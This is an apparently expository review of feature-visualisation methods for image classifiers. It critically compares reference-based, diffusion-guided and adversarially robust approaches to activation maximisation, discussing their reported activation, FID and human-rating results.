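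Görgün and colleagues also added 5, 10 and then 20 images from outside the class to the references. CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.62% to 61.03%, 56.20% and 47.30%, and FID rose to 113.30, but ResNet50's own accuracy never fell below 99.8%. The content of the picture therefore depends heavily on the reference photographs, and the network's classification of the result does not show when some of them don't belong. References from the test set worked nearly as well as training photographs, with a recognition rate of 61.63%, so the method does not need the exact images the network was trained on.

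### Weighting by relevance

Relying on reference photographs brings back the problem that optimisation was meant to avoid. Many photographs of birds contain grass, so a VITAL image for a unit that detects beaks could contain grass too.

For units inside the network, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before sorting. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the target unit, dividing its activation among the activations that contributed to it. Suppose a channel has activations of 5 on an animal's ear and 4 on the grass, and the target unit detects ears. If the relevance scores are 0.9 and 0, the weighted values are 4.5 and 0, so the image is no longer optimised to reproduce the grass activation.

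Görgün and colleagues support this step only with pictures. For a ResNet50 unit that detects ears, they show a channel in an earlier block that responds to the background but has little relevance, and the weighted image contains less irrelevant material. They do not report how often background remains with and without the weighting, or how much each version excites the unit.

Görgün and colleagues also applied the weighting to class logits. The image for "agaric" then lost the mushroom's stem and showed only its cap and the colour of its spore print. They describe this as a trade-off between how easily people understand an image and how faithful it is to the model's reasoning. Their main results for classes use the unweighted version, so by their own account the high recognition rates are for the less faithful images.

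The results for 90 units inside ResNet50 are more informative about activation. A VITAL image excited its unit more than a photograph from the unit's top 50 in about 56% of comparisons, compared with 26% for MACO and 31% for the Fourier method mentioned earlier. VITAL thus produced stronger responses than two methods that try to maximise them. Its reference images probably account for some of this, because they are enlarged patches full of whatever the unit prefers, whereas the comparison images seem to have been whole photographs, in which the preferred feature may cover only a small area.

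In another example, Görgün and colleagues found that the units most relevant to "pineapple" in ResNet50 seem to detect collections of fruit, which they took as a sign of overfitting. They may be right, since many training photographs show pineapples among other fruit. But for the same reason, the reference patches could contain other fruit even if the units responded only to the pineapple. Measuring the units' responses to real photographs with the other fruit removed would distinguish these explanations.

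### Studies with people

In the main study, 58 participants completed three tasks. In the first, they rated from 1 to 5 how well an image matched a class name. In the second, they rated on the same scale how well an image for an inner unit matched photographs that strongly excite that unit. In both tasks, VITAL received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods. In the third, participants described an unlabelled image in their own words, and a language model measured how similar each description was to the class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of MACO or DeepInversion. Its weakest images, at the 5th percentile, scored close to 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the other methods.

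The design of the rating task for inner units favours VITAL, because VITAL makes its images match highly activating patches and participants judged how well the images resembled highly activating photographs. The free descriptions are better evidence, since participants were given no hints about the answer. They show that people can tell which class an image belongs to, but people could also do this with a photograph from the reference set.

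In a separate study in the appendix, 42 people chose between options under an established protocol that tests whether visualisations help people predict a unit's response.

| Method | Correct, 4 class logits | Confidence (of 3) | Correct, 9 inner units | Confidence (of 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VITAL | 100% | 2.81 | 95.24% | 2.43 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 2.62 | – | – |
| MACO | 92.86% | 2.51 | 88.89% | 2.14 |
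| Fourier | 90.48% | 2.45 | 87.30% | 2.05 |

The differences are much smaller than in the ratings. The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for the class logits and 126 for the inner units. If those were the totals, VITAL beat MACO by 3 answers on the logits and 8 on the inner units, margins that could be due to chance. Neither study reports results for people who saw only the reference photographs, so it is unclear whether participants learned anything from VITAL's images that they would not have learned from the photographs.

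## Using a generative model to keep the image realistic

VITAL takes its realism from 50 photographs picked for each unit. A generative model can supply realism more generally, because it has learned what photographs look like from a large collection. The program adjusts the generative model's inputs, or the process by which it makes a picture, instead of adjusting the image directly. The results usually look far more natural than MACO's, but they depend on the generative model as well as the network being studied.

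### From a GAN to a text prompt

Anh Nguyen and colleagues introduced the search through a generator's codes in 2016. Their generator was a GAN, which learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from photographs. The search can only reach images the generator can produce, which excludes static but may also exclude images the researcher needed to see.

Later methods use diffusion models, which learn to predict the random noise added to photographs during training. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion also take a written prompt, which influences every step.

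Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *DiffExplainer*, leave the diffusion model as it is and search for the prompt:

t* = argmax_t E_z[a(G(z, t))].

Here z is the starting noise, t is the prompt, a list of vectors used in place of words, and E_z is the average over different starting noises. The program draws new noise at every step of the search, because with fixed noise the prompt would adapt to that one pattern and fail on others. The gradient has to run back through the whole denoising process, so the method uses a fast diffusion model that needs fewer than ten denoising steps.

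Pennisi and colleagues argue that their prompt search reveals biases that a GAN hides. For CaffeNet's "bee" output, the 2016 method produced bees, while the optimised prompt drifted towards flowers. For "dog sled" their search produced dogs, snow and trees but no sled, and for "flagpole" it produced the US flag. If the flower pictures score highly, they show that flowers alone can make CaffeNet predict a bee. It is less clear that the GAN hid anything, because the images were compared only by eye. If the GAN's bees scored higher, they would be the better result, since the search aims for the highest score. The prompt search also sometimes gets stuck and returns unclear images, depending on the random seed.

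Optimised vectors need not correspond to any words, so *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for real words. A language model fills the blanks in a sentence, and the program adjusts a few vectors placed in front of the sentence to change which words the model picks. Stable Diffusion then draws the completed sentence. The gradient through this long chain is weak, so the program also trains the vectors to make the model favour the words that have worked best on average so far. Without this extra objective, the average score fell from 75.43 to 11.83.

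Carnemolla and colleagues tested 30 ImageNet classes, half of which the classifier recognises mainly by the object and half mainly by things that accompany it. Their scores seem to be the number of images out of 100 that activated the target class. For the classes recognised by the object, the optimised words scored 87.86 and a prompt with just the class name scored 86.40. For the other classes, the scores were 63.00 and 43.06. The search therefore added almost nothing where the class name was already a good description, but helped a lot where the classifier relied on context. The scores vary widely between classes, though, with standard deviations of 15 to 39. DiffExplainer scored only 39.83, but this test used captions derived from it instead of its optimised vectors, so it doesn't show how well the vectors work.

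Real words may be too coarse for units inside a network. Zhou and colleagues tested DEXTER on one such feature and show that its best image reached an activation of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. Their explanation is that prompts can produce only some natural images, and the ones that excite a given feature may not be among them. DiffExplainer's prompt vectors, which are not limited to words, averaged 15.34 over 100 features, so a prompt can at least excite internal features strongly.

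### Searching the noise as well

For a given prompt, the starting noise determines most of a picture's layout. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) therefore optimises the noise too, along with a separate set of text vectors for every denoising step. Its diffusion process adds no new randomness, so the image is a fixed function of these inputs and the gradient can be propagated back to all of them.

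Because there are so many inputs, the search's starting point matters. An AI model first lists the objects in the training photographs that most excite the neuron being visualised. Stable Diffusion then draws each object, and the search starts from the object with the highest average activation. Some of the final image's content therefore comes from photographs, as it does in VITAL.

The search can still find distinctions that a list of objects would miss. Augustin and colleagues visualised four neurons in an ImageNet classifier that all respond to some kind of water. Each neuron responded strongly to the images made for it but not to those made for the other three. If the generator had just produced its usual picture of water each time, each neuron would have responded similarly to all the images.

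DiG-IN reaches somewhat lower activations because it keeps images realistic. Augustin and colleagues compared it with a "feature attack", which optimises the image without a generator. The attack reached higher activations, but its images consisted mostly of artificial patterns and tended to lower the classifier's confidence in the class normally associated with the neuron. For a neuron associated with "fiddler crab", DiG-IN added sand to a photograph to raise the activation and removed sand to lower it. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly with the sand, although the crab hardly changed.

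### A minimum for every image or an average for the set

All of these searches raise the activation and rely on the generator to limit the loss of realism. Zhou and colleagues start by asking which distribution of images to aim for. Under a hard constraint, every image must exceed a threshold activation, and the closest distribution to that of natural images is the natural one with all images below the threshold removed. Under a soft constraint, only the average activation must reach a target, and the closest distribution is the tilted one.

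The soft version uses the tilted distribution, which is the closest to natural images in KL divergence of all distributions with the same average activation.

For example, suppose a unit's activation over natural images has a standard normal distribution, and a researcher keeps only images with activations above 2. About 2.3% of natural images qualify. Their average activation is 2.37, and the KL divergence of their distribution from the natural one is −log 0.0228, or 3.78 nats. The tilted distribution with the same average activation has a KL divergence of only 2.37²/2, or 2.82 nats.

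The hard set also only partly represents strong responses, because 73% of its images have activations between 2 and 2.5, which Zhou and colleagues call boundary bias. In the soft set, about 35% of images have activations below 2, so someone who looks at only four pictures from the set will often see one that excites the unit rather weakly.

Zhou and colleagues measured the difference in a toy model where each "image" is a point in the plane, and the points form four round clusters at the corners of a square. The activation depends only on the direction from the centre. It is 0 in the direction of one cluster and rises to 8 in the opposite direction, with an average of 4 over the natural distribution. They measured distance from the natural distribution by total variation, which is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. It ranges from 0 for identical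 distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

| Mean activation | Distance, soft | Distance, hard | Change when the target rises by 0.08, soft | Same change, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.203 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 0.314 | 0.418 | 0.015 | 0.032 |
| 7 | 0.510 | 0.620 | 0.019 | 0.035 |

For the hard constraint, this distance is the share of natural images that the threshold discards, so reaching an average activation of 7 means discarding 62% of them. The soft constraint gives a smaller distance at every level, but its advantage shrinks from 26% to 18% as the target approaches the maximum. Even the best possible set moves steadily away from natural images as the activation rises. The guarantee for the soft constraint covers only KL divergence, so the table is separate evidence that it also does better by another measure.

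The last two columns show how much the set changes if the researcher asks for slightly more activation. At an average of 6, the hard set changes about twice as much as the soft one. A threshold chosen by eye can therefore affect which pictures represent a unit, and so what the unit seems to mean.

### Adding the unit's gradient at each denoising step

Sampling from the tilted distribution requires a model of natural images, and Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. Their method, EnergyDPS, leaves the prompt and the starting noise alone and intervenes while the model removes the noise. From random noise, it repeats these steps:

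1. The diffusion model predicts the clean image x̂₀ from the current noisy image x_i.
2. An ordinary denoising step combines x_i with this prediction and a little new noise to give x′_{i−1}.
3. The program runs x̂₀ through the network under study and computes how its activation would change if x_i changed.
4. It adds this gradient to the result: x_{i−1} = x′_{i−1} + ζ_i β ∂a(x̂₀)/∂x_i.

The network under study receives the predicted clean image instead of x_i. It never learned to process heavy noise, so its activation on x_i would mean little. The method needs no separate training for each unit and works with any activation that has a gradient.

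The number β sets how strongly the unit influences the image. At β = 0 the method produces ordinary samples from the diffusion model, and larger values favour higher activations. In theory β is the exponent of the tilted distribution, but the algorithm uses it only in the product ζ_i β, where ζ_i is a step size, so the researcher adjusts β until the images reach the desired activation.

Zhou and colleagues call EnergyDPS a faithful sampler of the tilted distribution in their main text, but an approximation in their appendix. The exact correction at each step would account for every clean image that could lie beneath the noise, whereas EnergyDPS uses a single prediction, which in the early steps is a blur of many possibilities. If the noise could still turn into either a cat or a bicycle, the network receives a mixture of both, and a unit that detects wheels may respond much less to the mixture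 than to a bicycle. Learning the exact correction would require training another model for every unit and every β, which is impractical for thousands of features.

Two practical adjustments take the method further from the theory. First, when an image's activation exceeds a cap, the program switches the guidance off for that step. This prevents extreme images, some of which the tilted distribution would include. Second, the program calculates the activation as 0.3 times the highest response at any position plus 0.7 times the average positive response over all positions. According to Zhou and colleagues, this helps suppress repetitive textures, so it works partly as a regulariser.

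In the toy model, EnergyDPS stayed closer to the natural distribution than either selecting the strongest points or regularised optimisation. But the comparison with optimisation was hardly fair, because EnergyDPS used the exact denoising formula for the four clusters, while the regulariser only rewarded points for being higher in the plane, which is unrelated to where the clusters are. A regulariser based on the density of the points would have been a stronger baseline.

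A good generative model does not remove the trade-off. For one DINOv3 feature, Zhou and colleagues made 2,000 images at each of three guidance strengths and compared them with 2,000 unguided images. At average activations of 6.17, 10.28 and 16.17, the KID was 29.7, 49.5 and 64.7. Two unguided sets had a KID of 0.32 from each other and an activation near zero. KID cannot separate an unavoidable change of content from unnatural detail, so these increases do not show that the images looked less like photographs. The feature seems to respond to heart shapes, and 2,000 real photographs of hearts would also differ greatly from 2,000 ordinary images.

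Varying the activation strength can also reveal more about what a feature responds to. In a single illustrative case from Zhou and colleagues, images that weakly activated a tennis-related feature showed green surfaces and court lines, often with no clear ball. As the activation rose, a ball appeared and the surroundings became more varied. Someone who saw only the most strongly activating images would conclude that the feature detects balls and miss its response to courts.

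### A comparison at matched activation

The main test of EnergyDPS used DINOv3, an image model trained without class labels. The units were features that a second model had extracted from one of DINOv3's middle layers. Zhou and colleagues drew 100 features at random from those with high activations and tuned each method to reach about the same activation. They then scored image quality with QualiCLIP, which relies on CLIP, and NRQM, which was originally a measure for enlarged photographs. Neither score requires a reference image.

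Four people and two AI models also rated the images without knowing which method had made them. For each feature, they saw a grid of four images, described what the images had in common and rated how clear that common element was, from 1 to 4. Higher values are better in every column except activation, which was meant to be equal.

| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite |
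| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

EnergyDPS ranks first on every measure of quality or clarity, at an activation slightly below MACO's. Comparing methods at similar activations gives better evidence than comparing each at whatever activation it reaches, because a method could otherwise rank higher just by exciting the feature less.

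In the table, EnergyDPS has an NRQM of 6.78, almost the same as the prompt-based method DiffExplainer (6.75) and far higher than MACO (4.49). Zhou and colleagues misreport this in the text, where they describe EnergyDPS as comparable to MACO and higher than prompt-based generation. That description would fit one feature they list separately, for which EnergyDPS scored 8.86, MACO 8.16 and DiffExplainer 3.89.

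The human averages also don't quite match the individual scores. The four raters' scores average 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer, which puts MACO ahead of DiffExplainer instead of slightly behind. EnergyDPS scores highest either way, and every rater preferred it, but they disagreed about how much better it was. One gave MACO 2.77 and EnergyDPS 2.90, while another gave them 1.02 and 3.57. With only four raters, the size of EnergyDPS's advantage in the human ratings is very uncertain.

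A more serious doubt concerns the MACO baseline. The appendix expands the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describes a method that optimises pixels directly, whereas the real MACO adjusts only the phases. If the description matches the code, the baseline lacked MACO's main constraint, and the test shows only that EnergyDPS produces clearer images than some form of pixel optimisation.

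EnergyDPS was also competitive for features from other layers, but its lead was not always large. In a later layer, its QualiCLIP score was 0.428 against 0.427 for the MACO baseline, although its NRQM was much higher, at 7.87 against 4.46. It took about 96 seconds per image, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer.

The target activations came from the four ImageNet photographs that excited each feature most. The test therefore shows that a generator can make clear images that excite a feature about as much as the strongest photographs do. It does not show whether the images would still look natural at activations that no photograph reaches, where activation maximisation has the most trouble.

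### Activation and FID in models of the brain

*Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao et al., 2026) reports activation and FID for the same targets, which few studies do. The targets are regions of the human brain. Its method, Vis-Lens, avoids searching separately for each image. It trains a network to turn CLIP's representation of a photograph, a list of 1,024 numbers, into a code and back.

The training also arranges the codes by brain response. Codes for photographs that raise a region's activity gather around one centre, and codes for photographs that lower it gather around another. The stronger the response, the more tightly the training holds the code to its centre. To make an exciting image, the program moves a photograph's code z towards the centre μ for high activity,

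z′ = αμ + (1 − α)z,

and turns z′ back into a CLIP representation, from which Stable Diffusion draws the picture. The method it competes with, BrainACTIV, fits a single straight direction in CLIP's representation space and moves every image along it. To lower the activity, it moves the other way.

The data came from people who looked at thousands of photographs in a scanner. The activations below are changes in the response that another model predicts for the new images, not brain measurements.

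| Region | Activation, Vis-Lens | Activation, BrainACTIV | FID, Vis-Lens | FID, BrainACTIV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TE2p | 0.242 | 0.207 | 172.71 | 225.77 |
| IP0 | 0.498 | 0.463 | 173.34 | 213.17 |
| IP1 | 0.153 | 0.044 | 178.01 | 200.14 |
| OPA (places) | 0.699 | 0.699 | 166.01 | 225.37 |
| OFA (faces) | 1.052 | 1.155 | 173.66 | 216.15 |
| FFA (faces) | 0.891 | 0.976 | 153.70 | 256.44 |
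| EBA (bodies) | 0.963 | 1.160 | 137.33 | 188.59 |

In TE2p, IP0 and IP1, Vis-Lens has both the higher activation and the lower FID. In the MACO ablation, too, a better method improved both. In the fusiform face area (FFA), Vis-Lens has 9% lower activation and a 40% lower FID. In the body area (EBA), it has 17% lower activation and a 27% lower FID. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their method helps most in regions that respond to a mixture of things, because a single direction already works well for regions that prefer one category.

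The trade-off between activation and realism in the FFA may be smaller than it appears, because activation and FID describe different sets of images. Each FID pools 1,000 images meant to raise the region's activity with 1,000 meant to lower it. BrainACTIV is particularly bad at lowering activity. In OFA, for instance, the images meant to lower it raised the predicted response by 0.213. If its activity-lowering images are also less natural, they could account for much of its high FID, and its activity-raising images might be nearly as realistic as those of Vis-Lens. Separate FIDs for the two directions, with both methods tuned to the same predicted response, would show how much the extra activation reduces realism.

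### Separating the network's contribution from the generator's

Suppose a unit responds to a smooth curve with a bright highlight. A generator trained on photographs might produce a spoon, a common object with such a curve. The image would look natural and activate the unit strongly, but the handle and the table underneath would come from the generator. A researcher could easily mistake the unit for a spoon detector. Pennisi and colleagues raised this objection against GANs, but it also applies to diffusion models, including their own.

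If a generated image excites a unit as strongly as the best photographs do, the generator has not simply ignored the unit. But many different pictures can produce the same activation, and Zhou and colleagues showed how different they can be. They added a second objective to EnergyDPS that rewarded similarity, according to CLIP, to a description of a great white shark under water. Across four images, the similarity score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed completely, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Rewarding similarity to a fixed reference image had the same effect.

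Zhou and colleagues use this result as a warning about methods that rely on text or class labels to study internal features. It is also a warning about their own generator. With the text objective f included at weight η, the log density of the images is

log q(x) = log p(x) + βa(x) + ηf(x) + constant.

The diffusion model supplies log p(x), which is added in the same way as the text objective f. If f can change the picture without changing the activation, so can a different p. But a researcher has a reason to use p, because it represents ordinary photographs, and no comparable reason to favour sharks.

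Changing the generator is therefore one way to find out what it contributes. Zhou and colleagues replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. QualiCLIP fell from 0.579 to 0.479, and NRQM barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. They take the drop as a sign that a narrow prior distorts the explanation. But the face model still scored higher than the MACO baseline on both measures, although most of the 100 features presumably have little to do with faces. These scores evidently don't measure whether a picture explains the right thing. It would be more useful to know which content appeared with both generators, since that content would be more likely to come from the network under study.

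Another control is to keep the generator fixed and change the unit. Zhou and colleagues ran EnergyDPS on 100 neurons and 100 extracted features. GPT-5.4 gave the neurons an average clarity of 2.24 and the features 2.90, and rated 28% of the neurons and 74% of the features above 2.5. If the generator alone had made the images clear, the two groups should have scored about the same. The result fits the common view that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but it doesn't show that the concept in each clear set of images is the correct one.

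To try to mislead the generator, Carnemolla and colleagues planted wrong words in DEXTER's initial prompt, such as "lion" when the target class was "tiger". They report that the search consistently recovered features of the right class. This suggests that the search can recover from a bad starting prompt, since it can replace the planted words. However, the search cannot change Stable Diffusion's own tendencies, such as what it usually draws around a tiger.

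A stronger check is to test the finding on real photographs. Augustin and colleagues used DiG-IN to generate images on which two classifiers disagreed, one of them built from CLIP. The images suggested that the CLIP classifier mistakes stone arch bridges for steel ones, waffles for waffle irons, and spoons on wooden tables for wooden spoons. The researchers then searched a large collection of web images for similar real pictures and found the same errors. In ImageNet's validation set, the classifier labelled 14% of the photographs of viaducts "steel arch bridge". Since the errors also occur on real photographs, it no longer matters how much the generator contributed to the images that suggested them.

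Although real photographs can confirm what a generator shows, they can't reveal what it leaves out. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may favour natural-looking explanations and miss evidence that matters to the model but does not look natural. This happens because the tilted distribution multiplies p(x) by a factor. If the generator gives a pattern a probability of practically zero, only an enormous β could make it appear, however strongly the unit responds to it. This may be acceptable when studying how a unit behaves on ordinary photographs, but the generator may also exclude the strange inputs that could make a network fail, which is a problem for anyone looking for them.

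## Classifiers trained to resist small perturbations

MACO, VITAL and the generator-based methods change how the program searches for an image, but one can also change the network. If a classifier's training includes photographs altered to fool it, plain gradient ascent on its class scores often produces recognisable objects without a fixed spectrum, reference photographs or a generator. How much realism is lost in getting a strong response therefore depends on the network as well as the search method.

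### Training on the worst perturbation

Small changes to a photograph can make an ordinary classifier mislabel it. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested a ResNet-50 that classified 76.13% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.13% when a program could alter each photograph to cause errors, by a Euclidean distance of up to 3 with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in an image, a change of that size shifts each number by about 2 of 255 brightness levels, which people would hardly notice.

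Adversarial training prepares a network for such changes. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss L on images x with labels y. Adversarial training instead solves

min_θ average over (x, y) of [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ; x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is reached at the perturbation δ, no longer than ε, that increases the current network's loss the most. The program searches for this δ by taking gradient steps on the pixels, as in activation maximisation, but the steps increase the loss instead of a unit's activation, and the image stays within ε of the photograph. Engstrom and colleagues used ε = 3 and seven steps. The program then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the perturbed photograph correctly, and searches for new perturbations using the new weights.

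Training a linear classifier to resist small perturbations can make it rely less on faint patterns. Suppose a coarse pattern has strength +10 in one class and −10 in the other, and a fine pattern has strength +0.1 and −0.1. The margin is the score w·x, counted as positive when the classification is correct. Weights of (1, 1) give a margin of 10.1 and weights of (1, 0.01) give 10.001, so the first weights are very slightly better under ordinary training. The worst perturbation of length ε lowers the margin by ε‖w‖. With ε = 1, the margins become about 8.7 and 9.0, so the second weights are better. The fine pattern is as reliable a sign of the class as the coarse one, but a perturbation of this length can be ten times as strong as the fine pattern.

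Gradient ascent on the second classifier adds very little of the fine pattern to the image. In the earlier two-direction example, it would reach an activation of 10 with a loss of about 1 nat instead of 1,250.

### Recognisable objects without a regulariser

Engstrom and colleagues maximised the activation of single units in the layer before the logits, in a standard and a robust ResNet-50. They took 200 steps of length 1 from photographs or noise, with no penalty or random transformation. Their limit of 1,000 on the distance from the starting image had no effect, because two images of this size can be at most 388 apart. The standard network's images looked meaningless or stayed close to the starting image. The robust network's images showed recognisable patterns, such as stripes, and the same pattern appeared from different starting points. The test photographs that excited a unit most also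 contained its pattern, which is some evidence that the pattern matters in real images. All these comparisons were made by eye.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) measured the realism of their generated images. Their robust ResNet-50 also used ε = 3 for ImageNet, and ε = 0.5 for CIFAR-10. To make an ImageNet picture, they started from a random blurry image and took 60 steps that lowered the loss for the chosen class, staying within a distance of 40 of the start.

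They scored the results with FID and the Inception Score. The Inception Score is high when Inception v3 confidently assigns each image to one class and the images together cover many classes. It does not compare the images with photographs. BigGAN and WGAN-GP, in the table below, were GANs from the same period.

| Source of the images | Inception Score, ImageNet (higher is better) | FID, ImageNet (lower is better) | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 |
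| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real photographs | 331.9 | – | 11.2 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 7.4 | 9.22 |
| WGAN-GP | 11.6 | – | 8.4 |
| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 36.0 | 7.5 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier beats BigGAN on the Inception Score, but its FID is almost five times as high. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to get confident predictions from other networks too, including Inception. GAN training directly rewards realism, which favours a low FID. The Inception Score is therefore a poor measure of realism for any image optimised for an ImageNet class.

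An FID of 36.0 is still far below the 231 to 313 that Fel and colleagues reported for MACO, but the starting images account for part of the difference. Santurkar and colleagues drew them from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the photographs in the target class, so they already had plausible colours, a rough layout and some variety. The choice of starting images can change the FID greatly. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists FIDs of 30.74 and 177.92 on CIFAR-10 for the same robust classifier with two different ways of choosing them. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) repeated the approach of Santurkar and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and reported an FID of 85.12. It is safer to conclude that robust training makes the objects recognisable than that it makes the images realistic as a set.

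Engstrom and colleagues also found that they could alter a photograph almost invisibly so that a standard network's features for it nearly matched those of a different photograph. This affects the plausibility score, because a small distance in a standard network's feature space does not guarantee that two images look alike. With the robust network, matching the features usually produced an image that resembled the target.

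### Why the gradients look meaningful

The gradient of a robust classifier at a photograph tends to outline the object, while that of a standard classifier looks like static. Researchers call a gradient that outlines the object perceptually aligned. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) explains this alignment by how a network responds to two kinds of noise. The paper assumes that photographs lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images. On-manifold noise moves a photograph along the surface, towards other possible photographs, while off-manifold noise moves it away from the surface.

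Let g be the gradient at a photograph and g_off the part that points off the manifold. Small random noise of variance σ² per pixel changes the output by an average squared amount of σ²‖g‖², and the off-manifold part of the noise contributes σ²‖g_off‖². The share of the network's sensitivity that is off-manifold is therefore

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖².

If a network hardly reacts to off-manifold noise, its gradient must lie almost entirely along the manifold, so a small step along it leads towards another possible photograph.

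It is less obvious why adversarial training has this effect, since it penalises sensitivity in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the network needs some on-manifold sensitivity to tell a cat from a dog. It needs none off the manifold, where there are no photographs to classify, so training can remove off-manifold sensitivity without reducing accuracy. They acknowledge that this argument is not a proof.

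Their experiments fit this explanation well. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing pressure towards robustness, and estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. With little pressure, the classifiers were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. As the pressure grew, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. Under still more pressure, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients most resembled those of a diffusion model at an intermediate level of robustness, so making a classifier more robust does not always make its gradients more meaningful.

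Clearer gradients help even when a generator makes the images realistic. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), a diffusion model produced better images with guidance from a robust classifier than from a standard classifier, given the same random seed and class label.

The theorem covers only small steps from a photograph, whereas activation maximisation often starts from noise and moves far from it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) optimised images from uniform noise on 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers. They stopped once the target class reached a probability of 90%, well above the 60% to 70% that robust classifiers usually give photographs they classify correctly. One classifier withstood attacks on 43.21% of test images, yet all its optimised images were unrecognisable.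 The most robust of the four classifiers whose images they compare in detail withstood attacks on 71.07% of test images, but it produced recognisable objects for only a few classes, such as horse, dog and deer.

Salvatore and colleagues also found that the standard classifier's images have a flat frequency spectrum, like white noise, and that the spectra of robust classifiers' images are closer to those of photographs without matching them. The standard classifier's images are mostly the starting noise, which also has a flat spectrum, because the classifier reaches 90% confidence after very small changes. The same caveat applies to their estimate that a standard ResNet-50's confident images for an ImageNet class vary in over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. The estimate is good evidence that confident images lie close to almost any noise image, but not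 that the network responds more strongly to white noise than to other images.

### Recent models

In *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers against their own optimised images. During training, they changed images from an unrelated collection to raise the classifier's logits overall, then taught the classifier to give these images low values and real photographs high ones. They combined this with ordinary adversarial training. With ConvNeXt-Large, a modern convolutional network, the resulting pictures matched the quality of those from VAR-d16, a dedicated image generator, and surpassed those from two strong diffusion models on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. Gradient ascent on a classifier can evidently produce very realistic images, but this classifier is in effect also a generative model.

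A classifier that yields realistic images may still categorise objects differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. For each pair of classifiers, the researchers searched a GAN's inputs for images that the two confidently assigned to different classes, then asked 60 people to choose between those classes. Each classifier's choice matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made with it, while the majority choice of other people matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

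The four classifiers average about 50% agreement with people by design, because one of the two classifiers always agrees with the person. No classifier did much better than the rest, though people mostly agreed with each other. In a fairer test, 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the images agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. One robust classifier can thus confidently label an image a lion while another labels it something else, so a clear visualisation from one is weak evidence about the others.

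### What robustness costs

Engstrom and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 classified 57.90% of ImageNet photographs correctly, 18 percentage points fewer than the standard one. When they merged many ImageNet classes into nine broad groups, such as "dog" and "bird", the gap was smaller, with the robust model at 92.39% and the standard one at 98.01%. Santurkar and colleagues report an accuracy of only 45% for their ImageNet model. On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues report 96.10% for standard training and between 82% and 88% for nine adversarially trained versions of the same architecture.

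Newer robust models are much more accurate. The four that Reznik and colleagues used classify between 71.0% and 79.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, though they resist a different kind of perturbation, in which each pixel value can change by up to 4/255. The best of them is more accurate than the standard ResNet-50 from 2019, but it is also far larger, with almost 200 million parameters, so the comparison does not show that robustness no longer reduces accuracy.

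Adversarial training produces a different network, which is the more serious drawback for interpretation. Engstrom and colleagues see this as an advantage over regularisers, because the preference for visible patterns is now part of the model itself. The resulting image is faithful to the robust network, but it is not direct evidence about a standard one. If a hospital uses a standard classifier, a clear image from a robust version could omit the faint pattern that the hospital's classifier relies on.

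Pictures from a robust network can still expose that network's flaws. Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier to tell horses from zebras and used it to turn zebras in photographs into horses. The results were implausible, apparently because the classifier associated "horse" with blue sky. Small perturbations cannot change the colour of the whole sky, so adversarial training does not discourage the classifier from using such cues.

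### Whether the unnatural image is a correct answer

These experiments support the view that the noise-like images from standard networks correctly show what raises a unit's activation. Engstrom and colleagues ran the same search without a regulariser on a standard network and a robust one, and only the robust one produced recognisable patterns, so the difference must come from the networks. The standard network is sensitive to faint patterns, as its accuracy of 0.13% under attack confirms. On this view, a regulariser that removes the noise hides that sensitivity. Some of the hidden patterns may even be useful to the network, an idea that Salvatore and colleagues attribute to a 2019 paper by Ilyas and others.

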